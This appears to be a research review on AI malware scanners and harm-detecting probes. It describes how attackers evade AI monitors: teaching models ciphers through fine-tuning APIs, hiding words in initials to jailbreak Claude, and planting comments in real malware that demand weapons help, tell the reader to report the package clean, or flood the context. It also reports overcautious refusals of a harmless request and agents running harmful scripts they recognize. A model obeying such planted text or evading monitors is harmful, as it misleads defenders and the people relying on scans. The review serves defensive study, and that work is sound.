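One pair of programs isn't enough, even with many runs, because the result might depend on something peculiar to those programs. The test would need dozens of pairs with different kinds of harm, and a time limit long enough for an agent to run a program if it decides to.

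The sandbox can distort the results. Jones and colleagues found that models usually took real websites for development environments when the sites appeared at a local address. An agent that notices it is in a sandbox might reasonably conclude that deleting a folder called "backups" is harmless, and run a program it would refuse to run on a company's server. Experimenters can make the environment look like an ordinary work computer, but they should also search the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test and report those runs separately.

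## Measurements inside the model

In the matched test, the experimenter has to ask the model in a separate session what a file does. Researchers who can record the model's activations can instead check them, while the agent works, for signs that the model has identified what the file does.

Suppose an agent runs a script that deletes a company's backups. Researchers have trained one small classifier to detect from the activations whether the model has identified the deletion, and another to detect whether it has classified the script as harmful. If both worked perfectly, they would separate the three failures described earlier:

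| Deletion detected | Harm detected | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model didn't understand the script |
| Yes | No | It understood the script but didn't judge it harmful |
| Yes | Yes | It recognized the harm and went ahead |

Real classifiers can miss information that is represented in the model in a complicated form, and they can flag harmless inputs that contain alarming words.

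### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe takes such a list, called *h*, and calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by the corresponding weight in *w*, adds up the results and adds a fixed offset *b*. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts this sum into the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful.

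Here is an invented example in which *h* has only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −2.

| Prompt | Label | h | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program that secretly wipes a company's backups | Harmful | (3, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Help me get into my colleague's email | Harmful | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| How can I kill a Python process? | Harmless | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |
| How do I make lentil soup? | Harmless | (0, 1) | −3 | 0.05 |

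The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one harmful and one harmless prompt, in which the harmful prompt scores higher. Here there are four pairs. The backup prompt scores higher than both harmless prompts. The email prompt scores higher than the soup question but lower than the Python question. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

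To train a probe, researchers run labelled prompts through the model, record *h* for each, and adjust *w* and *b* to bring *p* closer to 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The model doesn't change. If *y* is the correct label (1 or 0), the usual method adds a small multiple of (*y* − *p*)*h* to *w* and the same multiple of (*y* − *p*) to *b*. For the email prompt, *y* − *p* is 0.5. With a multiple of 0.1, *w* becomes (2.05, −1), *b* becomes −1.95, and *p* rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. Researchers repeat this step over many prompts, then test the probe on prompts not used in training.

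### Before and after a model learns a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a probe to detect conversations about biological weapons and tested whether it still worked on enciphered text. The probe's input, *h*, joins activations from all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe scores every token and averages the scores over stretches of 16 tokens. During training, it combines the eight highest averages so that a single alarming word has less influence.

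They enciphered the test prompts in five ways and ran the probe on each version. Then they taught the model each cipher by fine-tuning it (training it further) on enciphered chat conversations and explanations of its rules, and ran the same probe again without retraining the probe. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Cipher | Before the model learned it | After |
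|---|---|---|
| Characters written as number codes | 61.3% | 98.0% |
| Letters reordered by a number sequence | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Letters written as grid coordinates | 61.5% | 97.1% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.2% | 98.9% |
| Letters substituted | 61.5% | 98.7% |

The AUROC was 99.9% on plain text. The paper's abstract gives "over 98.85%" for the ciphers, which is near the top of the range in the detailed results.

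A linear probe only calculates a weighted sum, so it can't decode anything. Before the extra training, the activations contained little that the probe could use. Afterwards, an enciphered request produced activations similar enough to those of a plain request for the probe's old weights to work. A probe can therefore detect harm in a disguised request only if the model has at least partly decoded it. A low score on an encoded file could mean that the file is harmless or that the model couldn't read it.

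This matters more for agents than for chat models, because an agent can run a binary it doesn't understand, and a probe on its activations would then give no warning.

The scores before training were somewhat above 50%, perhaps because enciphering leaves clues such as the length of the text. He and colleagues infer from these low scores that the model couldn't read the ciphers. A separate decoding test would make that inference safer.

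The scores after training may partly reflect an easy test. The plain-text result closely matches the probe's results on a set that compares attempts to get weapons information with ordinary chat. A probe could do well on that set partly by detecting that a conversation is about biology. He and colleagues also tested the probe on plain-text biology conversations, some harmful and some not. On a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the probe scored 96% on the easier set and 68% on the biology conversations.

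### Ciphers taught through a fine-tuning service

When a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, a customer can teach the model a cipher with examples that look harmless, then use the cipher for harmful requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for testing defences against this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately for several legitimate purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, and for seven cipher attacks. They also tried two stronger ciphers, but left them out because the model couldn't write harmful answers in them.

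Their probe uses the activations of the prompt's last token at layer 32. They trained it on pooled activations from several of the fine-tuned models and held out three ciphers for testing. The first uses a type of letter substitution found in the training set, but with a new alphabet. The second hides each word of the message at the end of a line of verse, whereas a cipher in the training set hides it at the start. The third writes letters as grid coordinates and belongs to a family that was not in the training set.

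The researchers compared the probe with three other monitors: OpenAI's moderation filter, a Claude Sonnet model, and the fine-tuned model checking its own input. They told the last two to watch for ciphers. The table gives the share of harmful enciphered prompts that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Start of line (in training) | New alphabet | End of line | Grid coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
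| Moderation filter | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 45.8% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model | 87.4% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Claude flagged every prompt that looked scrambled but missed many that looked like poetry. Its instructions were to reject encrypted messages, so it may have detected the encryption without deciphering the text.

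The probe might have flagged prompts for being enciphered, not for being harmful. As in some of the chat experiments, every enciphered test prompt was harmful, so a monitor that flagged all enciphered text would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show that the probe can tell harmful from harmless messages in the same cipher. This limitation matters less to a company running a fine-tuning service, which would have reason to investigate a customer who had secretly taught its model a cipher.

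When the researchers trained the probe only on plain text, it did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to its training greatly improved detection, and adding more families brought smaller gains. The researchers conclude that the probe learned signs of harm that don't depend on the cipher. However, it could instead have learned to treat all enciphered prompts as harmful, if every enciphered prompt in its training set was harmful, as in the test. Adding harmless enciphered prompts would distinguish between the two explanations.

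The poor result with plain-text training seems to conflict with the study by He and colleagues, whose probe worked on five ciphers it had not been trained on. The measurements may explain part of the difference. The CIFR researchers reported accuracy, which depends on a cut-off, while AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If enciphering lowers every score by the same amount, harmful prompts can fall below the cut-off and still score higher than harmless ones. He and colleagues also used more layers and tokens, and their training data included attacks that split up or disguised harmful content.

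### A hidden word traced through Claude

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect. Circuit tracing instead starts from something the model wrote and works backwards through the calculations that led to it. This produces attribution graphs, which a software developer's blog describes as tracing the steps from a prompt to a response (Willison, 2025). Most points in a graph are "features", patterns of activity that researchers label by looking at the text that triggers them.

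In March 2025, Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one case, a request for bomb-making instructions hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Claude refused the plain request but partly complied with the disguised one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, restates the researchers' explanation that Claude was willing to comply when it had recognized that the request was about a bomb but not that it was about making one, and began to refuse only once it had combined the two.

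Claude had decoded the hidden word but had not yet understood the whole request. This was still a failure of understanding, even though Claude could have passed a test that asked only for the word. Once it had begun to comply, it continued partly because it needed to finish its sentence grammatically.

The researchers then examined a variant that spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters. Claude refused, and they expected the cause to be the same as for the plain request. But in the graph, the features for "bomb" led directly to features for harmful requests, and "make" had little influence. This suggested that Claude would refuse whatever the verb was. When the researchers replaced "make" with "detect", Claude still refused and wrongly described the harmless question as a request for help creating explosives. When they hid "bomb" in initials instead, Claude answered the same harmless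 question.

Researchers tested the explanation by changing Claude's activations. When they strongly suppressed the features for writing "bomb", the features for writing "making" fell to 1% of their original strength, and Claude's refusal mentioned a different forbidden topic. When they suppressed the features for refusing, Claude continued with "bomb detection", which correctly described the question.

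Claude refused both the original spaced-out request and a harmless version that the graph led the researchers to try, so its refusal of the original doesn't show that it understood the request. The graph couldn't fully explain the refusal because much of the relevant activity was in a part of the calculation that the method leaves unexplained. The researchers suspect that the spacing resembled attacks Claude had learned to refuse, but they found no direct evidence of this. They also warn that feature labels can be wrong. For example, one feature that looked specific to making bombs also responded strongly to usernames containing the word "bomb".

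### Descriptive names in obfuscated code

Obfuscation can also stop a model from using skills it has. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether open-weight models could tell if a statement about a Java program's result was true. In one example of how descriptive names help, Qwen2.5 7B saw a function called `binomialCoefficient`, recognized the formula and used it to work out the answer. After an obfuscator replaced the name and added useless steps, the model traced the program line by line and still got the right result.

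The researchers then tried to direct the models' attention to the lines that mattered. For each token a model writes, its attention heads assign weights to earlier tokens, and the weights in each head add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on the calculation. Rong and colleagues used static analysis to find the parts of a program that depend on its input and also affect its output. They gave each token a relevance score *r* and changed its attention weight *a* to

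$$a'_k = \frac{a_k\,(r_k + \varepsilon)^\beta}{\sum_j a_j\,(r_j + \varepsilon)^\beta}.$$

Here β sets the strength of the change and ε is a tiny number that prevents errors in the calculation. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to an unused variable, 0.3 to a loop and 0.2 to a return statement, with relevance scores of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 respectively. With β = 1 and ε small enough to ignore, the weights become about 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33. The researchers made this change in roughly a quarter of the heads in some later layers. They didn't retrain the models or remove any code.

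These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on two sets of programs:

| Correct answers | HumanEval-X | HumanEval-X, steered | CruxEval-X | CruxEval-X, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 76% | | 83% | |
| Renamed | 40% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Dead code added | 71% | 77% | 66% | 77% |
| Flattened | 73% | 79% | 68% | 76% |
| Extra function calls | 72% | 76% | 77% | 83% |

Renaming lowered accuracy by 36 points on HumanEval-X but only 9 on CruxEval-X. This is consistent with the model relying on descriptive names, because at least some CruxEval-X functions already have names like `f` and renaming them removes less information. The 40% accuracy is surprisingly low for a question with two possible answers. Rong and colleagues found many more malformed replies among the wrong answers than among the right ones, so misunderstanding may not explain the whole drop. Other models may depend less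 on names, since the reasoning models Le and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy when names became meaningless.

Rong and colleagues compared the attention models gave to the program with the attention they gave to the written instructions. In successful runs, obfuscation shifted attention in the last layers towards the code. The comparison didn't separate names from the rest of the code, so it doesn't show directly that models focus on names. The researchers' labels for the models' written explanations are also weak evidence of reliance on names, because they found superficial clues in only 6% of the explanations for original code and 11% of those for obfuscated code.

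Steering gives better evidence about the cause of the errors. Since it restored most of the lost accuracy without retraining, Qwen2.5 7B must have been able to follow many of the programs it had got wrong. Listing the important parts of the code in the prompt generally helped less. Steering did not help when the obfuscator disguised arithmetic (accuracy was 67.2% without it and 67.1% with it). In those programs the difficulty was within a single expression, so directing attention to the right line wasn't enough.

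The method needs access to the model's internals and a program that the static analysis tool can process. In a set of 820 longer programs, the tool could analyse only 152. None of the main tests used malware, so they don't show whether steering would improve detection.

### Alarming words and shifting scores

Many harmless requests contain the same words as harmful ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that contrasts harmless requests, such as killing a Python process, with harmful ones, such as killing a person. He trained each probe on one of four base models and applied it unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from that base. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by no more than 0.03 on the derived ones.

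He then tested the base models' probes on another collection of prompts, using their default cut-off of *p* = 0.5.

| Type of prompt | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 59–81% |
| Harmless but alarming | 29–42% |
| Ordinary | 0–3% |

When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the derived reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. A monitor like this would interrupt a lot of legitimate work on security or medicine. He and colleagues saw a similar problem when most of their probes misclassified players' strategies for a game about spreading a disease as real plans.

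Tsatsos also trained a classifier on only the text of the prompts. Its AUROC on XSTest was 0.73, well below that of any probe. On the new harmful and alarming prompts it scored 0.64, while the probes ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, so at least one probe was hardly better than the text classifier. Enciphering a prompt prevents a probe from relying on the written words alone, but the probe may still react to alarming words once the model has decoded them.

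Even a probe that ranks prompts well can have a badly placed cut-off. In the four-prompt example, suppose a new model adds 2 to every sum. The order and the AUROC of 0.75 stay the same. With a cut-off of 0.9, the probe originally flagged only the backup prompt, but now it also flags the Python question, which scores 0.95.

In Tsatsos's tests, the probe's scores fell when he changed the prompts. A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of those in the new collection. Encoding or compiling a file could shift the scores too, so a cut-off chosen on source code might not work on binaries. Someone using the probe would need labelled examples of both harmful and harmless files in each form.

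### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model does. If an agent runs a script after a probe has detected harm, the model may have considered the harm and gone ahead, or the information may not have affected its decision. Tsatsos didn't measure behaviour, so his results don't show which happened. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to find out, as Anthropic did with the spaced-out word.

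The CIFR researchers used a probe to detect harm from a pattern in the model's activations. When they added this pattern to the activations, the model gave instructions in response to a sample hacking request. The same change had no meaningful effect on its answer to a harmless security question. This suggests that the pattern influenced the model's behaviour, but the paper's main text describes only these two prompts.

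They also removed the information that the first probe had used, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. Roughly the first 100 probes separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, and later probes stayed above chance until about the 300th. A monitor that checks only one pattern could therefore miss harm that appears in another. Some of the patterns might reflect differences between the datasets, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources.

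Other evidence suggests that different disguises affect models in similar ways. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a pattern of activations from one type of attack and used it to make quite different attacks less effective.

None of the probe studies described here tested bytecode, assembly or machine code. Researchers could do so by adding probes to the matched test from the previous section. They would train a probe on pairs of harmful and harmless source files, then apply it to the same programs as Base64 and as stripped binaries. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5 on the binaries, the model probably hadn't identified what the binaries do. Giving it the decompiled pseudocode would then be like teaching Llama a cipher. The AUROC should rise if the model can interpret the pseudocode.

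## Reports from deployed scanners and real malware

In the experiments above, researchers prepared the files and knew which ones were harmful. Security companies work with malware that attackers have used, and in 2026 several of them reported attempts to interfere with language models that scan code. A single report can show that attackers are trying a method, but not how often they try it or how often it works. The companies don't say how many files their scanners checked, and malware that fooled every scanner wouldn't be reported.

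### GuardBreaker

*GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 report by the Slovak security company ESET, described a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used in the early stages of an attack in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses and which brings in more malware. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors.

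The attackers had put a comment in the script asking for help building a nuclear weapon. The comment had no effect on what the script did, and ESET concludes that the attackers wrote it for a language model. They apparently hoped that a model scanning the file would treat the comment as a request, refuse it and stop before reaching the malicious code.

ESET calls this a very simple attempt at prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to change how the model behaves. Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the file as one sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The comment is in plain English, unlike the disguised inputs in most of the experiments. Even a model that could read the whole script would miss the malware if it stopped at the comment.

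In other recent attacks, the same group's malware checked whether analysis tools such as IDA were running, so the group evidently expects people to inspect its files. But ESET doesn't report that the target had an AI scanner or that the comment stopped one. Adding a comment takes little effort, so the attackers may have included it just in case. To measure its effect, researchers could run a scanner many times on the same malware and on harmless scripts, each with and without the comment.

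### When a scanner refuses

A refusal prevents harm when a user asks a chat model for help with a weapon, but when a scanner's model refuses to examine a file, the result depends on the software around it. Software that blocks only the files the model flags will let the unexamined file through, as if the model had called it clean.

In the earlier example of 1,000 files, the detector caught 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If attackers put a comment like UAC-0099's in 30 of those 100 and the model refuses to examine them, it still catches 80% of the other 70, or 56.

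| How the software treats a refusal | Harmful files flagged | Passed as clean | Sent for further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As "clean" | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| As "unresolved" | 56 | 14 | 30 |

A refusal should therefore always count as "unresolved", as should a scan that times out or reads only part of a file. ESET likewise advises that missing output should trigger further checks, and that no model should have sole authority to declare code safe. Even a completed scan can be weak evidence that a file is clean, as Project Ire's results on hard files showed.

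The further checks can be done without another language model. A simple text search would find this comment, and a request for nuclear weapons in an ordinary script is suspicious in itself. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president for AI, told Help Net Security that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET has an interest in this advice because it sells layered security products, but this example supports his claim.

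The "unresolved" label also creates work. Some harmless files, such as laboratory software that mentions dangerous viruses, may cause refusals too. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards steps that need human review and exploit the delay.

### Messages in public packages

In June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages on PyPI, including several that biologists use. The packages carried a worm that steals login credentials, and researchers call this wave of attacks Hades. Researchers at the security company Socket found that the malicious code began with a request for help producing biological and nuclear weapons. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, they thought the request was probably meant to make an AI tool refuse to analyze the code. StepSecurity, another security company, described instructions in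 the same campaign for any model reading the file to ignore the code below them and report the package as clean.

The second kind of message is more dangerous if it works. The surrounding software can detect a refusal, but a false "clean" report looks like the result of a normal scan. Treating refusals as unresolved doesn't protect against this, so an independent check has to run even when the model's report is clean.

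Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes a technical description of the malicious file. The forbidden text is in a long plain-English comment, and the malware after it is stored as character codes with a letter substitution similar to ROT13. According to the description, the text could cause a refusal or a premature verdict in a scanner that gives a model the beginning of a file without marking it as untrusted. But the description calls the trick "not a magical bypass against static detection", because conventional checks still work, such as searching for known patterns or for data that is too random to be ordinary code.

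A scanner could remove all comments before giving the code to a model, since comments never run. An attacker could then move the message into a string that the program stores but doesn't use. Removing strings is riskier, because they can contain evidence such as the address of the attacker's server.

ESET also mentions a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Its main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to fill the model's context. At about five tokens each, 40,000 repetitions would take up 200,000 tokens. If the scanner cut the file off there, the model would never receive the malicious script.

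Another Hades package contained code that searches the computer for the malware, but not the malware itself. SC Media reports that the attackers may have planned to install the malware separately. A scanner that checked only this package would have found no credential-stealing code, regardless of how capable its model was.

SecurityWeek reports 471 malicious artifacts across npm and PyPI in the attack, but nobody has reported how many AI scanners refused to examine them or passed them as clean. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* also describes evasion of AI scanners, but it covers the same campaign, so it isn't a separate case.

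At least some of the packages were easy to catch. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six of them within 30 minutes of publication. One warning sign, which a scanner can detect without reading the code, was that the attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool instead of the usual Python ones. Endor Labs doesn't say whether it used a language model to detect them.

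### Copying between attackers

There is some evidence that attackers copy these messages from one another. In September 2026 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, released CAIRN, which the group's *Tool Talk* describes as a toolkit for tracking malware that uses AI. CAIRN searches information about files for traces such as embedded prompts, the addresses of AI services, and text written to mislead AI scanners. It doesn't need to download or run the malware.

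Talos traced one technique, text meant to suppress analysis by an AI scanner, to an instructor who teaches security teams to imitate attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* reports that the technique appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in a real attack, which shows that it spread beyond one group. The article doesn't include the number of samples that contained it.

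Such messages are usually easier to find than a well-hidden backdoor. They only work if a model can read them, so an ordinary text search can usually find them too. Attackers can reword them to avoid a search for one exact phrase, but they must still contain a request or instruction that an AI scanner can recognize.

### Who should set the limits

Some security teams object to the refusals themselves. The Cisco Talos newsletter *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that safety filters controlled by outside AI companies can end up helping attackers. An agent that refuses during an investigation should pass the case to a person, but the attacker may finish during the delay. The newsletter recommends that security teams set their own limits and be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily with authorization.

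AI companies have reason to be careful about making exceptions for security teams, because attackers can claim to belong to one, and the models that Jones and colleagues tested often accepted such claims. A narrower exception might be easier to defend, such as letting verified customers use a model to describe and classify malware while it still refuses to write any.

Talos also tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work. More reasoning didn't reliably improve the analysis, and sometimes it led to weaker or blocked responses. GPT-5.2-Codex, by contrast, found far more backdoors in BinaryAudit at its highest effort setting. Talos advises teams to test models repeatedly on their own cases and record how often they get a usable answer, along with quality, time and cost. The newsletter doesn't publish Talos's own refusal rate.

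### Bytecode that source scanners skip

A scanner can also miss malware because it never opens the file that contains it. Chen and colleagues measured how often this could happen on PyPI. From the latest release of each package, they took at most one wheel (an archive prepared for installation) and one source archive, both uploaded within the previous five years.

| | Archives | Archives with bytecode | Bytecode files | Without matching source |
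|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 517,076 | 2,646 | 76,058 | 8,818 |
| Source archives | 517,077 | 4,702 | 151,472 | 19,301 |
| Other archives | 690 | 40 | 1,048 | 74 |
| Total | 1,034,843 | 7,388 | 228,578 | 28,193 |

Only 0.7% of the archives contained any bytecode, but about 12% of the bytecode files had no matching source in the same archive. Unmatched files for recent versions of Python were in 1,387 archives, or about one in 750.

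Decompilers produced source code for all of these bytecode files, so a scanner that overlooks them is usually missing a step. It could list the files, decompile them and give the source code to its model. Chen and colleagues didn't look for malware in the decompiled code, so the number of harmful files is unknown.

Of the 1,387 archives with unmatched bytecode, 562 (41%) also had signs that the package loads or builds code while it runs, compared with 23% of all archives. But the researchers searched for common text such as `eval(`, which many harmless programs contain, so the difference doesn't show that these packages are suspicious.

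On the files from PyPI, 50 runs of the inspection tools ended in a timeout or an unhandled error. In 42 of these, Python's own disassembler failed on files from a single package. The decompiler PyLingual still produced source code for all 42, so a scanner with a second tool could have continued.

Deliberately damaged bytecode caused worse failures. The researchers altered bytes in valid files, and some of the resulting files crashed a decompiler. Across real and damaged files, they found 17 kinds of tool failure, six of them on real files. They also ran damaged files in seven versions of Python, and every version crashed. They sorted these crashes into 1,009 groups, of which 25 involved loading the file and at least 925 occurred after Python had begun to execute it. Dynamic analysis, which runs the file, would therefore be exposed to many more of these crashes than a scanner that only loads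 it.

A crash, like a refusal, leaves the scanner without a verdict. A file that crashes Python probably wouldn't work as malware, but an attacker could put a damaged file in a package to stop the scanner, alongside a valid file that does the harm. Chen and colleagues don't report that anyone has done this.

### File sizes and analysis time

File size is another obstacle. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* covers a 2026 paper arguing that static analysis remains one of the hardest uses of generative AI. A single program can exceed 40 gigabytes, more than twice the size of ImageNet, a collection of over a million images that takes up about 17 gigabytes with its images downsized. Malware authors also pad their files to make them slower to inspect.

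Even if a model could take in four megabytes at a time, a 40-gigabyte program would fill its context 10,000 times. Related code may also be far apart, because a program can jump from one end of the file to the other between two steps.

The paper also rejects the comparison with coding assistants. A coding assistant has the original source and can run the program to test it, and normally nobody is trying to deceive it. A malware scanner often has only machine code that someone wrote to avoid detection. Tests can show in seconds that a program fails, but a trained analyst may need hours or weeks to confirm a malware verdict, so collecting reliable examples for training and testing takes a lot of expert time. Copyright also prevents researchers from freely sharing collections of commercial software, which helps explain why benchmarks such as BinaryAudit use open-source programs.

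In one demonstration, a set of AI agents took 46 minutes to analyse a modestly sized sample with no serious defences. At that speed, analysing the estimated 732,000 new malicious samples a day would require about 23,400 such sets running around the clock. Protected files would probably take longer, and agents often failed on them in laboratory tests. Help Net Security points out that a 46-minute analysis may still cost less than an expert's time, especially for a team with more alerts than it can examine. This supports using agents on selected files after faster tools have dealt with the rest.

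### Whether AI helps analysts

The evidence on whether these tools improve people's work is mixed. One study described in the article found that security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it, and had trouble noticing the tool's mistakes. The article doesn't give results for professionals working without AI, so the tool may have made them worse, or experience may have given little advantage on the task.

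EURECOM's more favourable result for novices is compatible with this study if AI explains unfamiliar code well but people can't tell when an explanation is wrong. Training may not solve this, because in research cited by the article, people taught about the risks of AI still tended to trust automated answers too much.

A survey of 482 reverse-engineering tools linked their limited use to poor usability and weak support for the way analysts work. An analyst may handle hundreds or thousands of alerts in a shift, and the paper argues that a tool has to explain its verdicts to be useful at that pace. Quarkslab's experience shows that a fluent explanation can be invented, so the tool should also give the address of the relevant function and the evidence for each claim so that the analyst can check the code directly.
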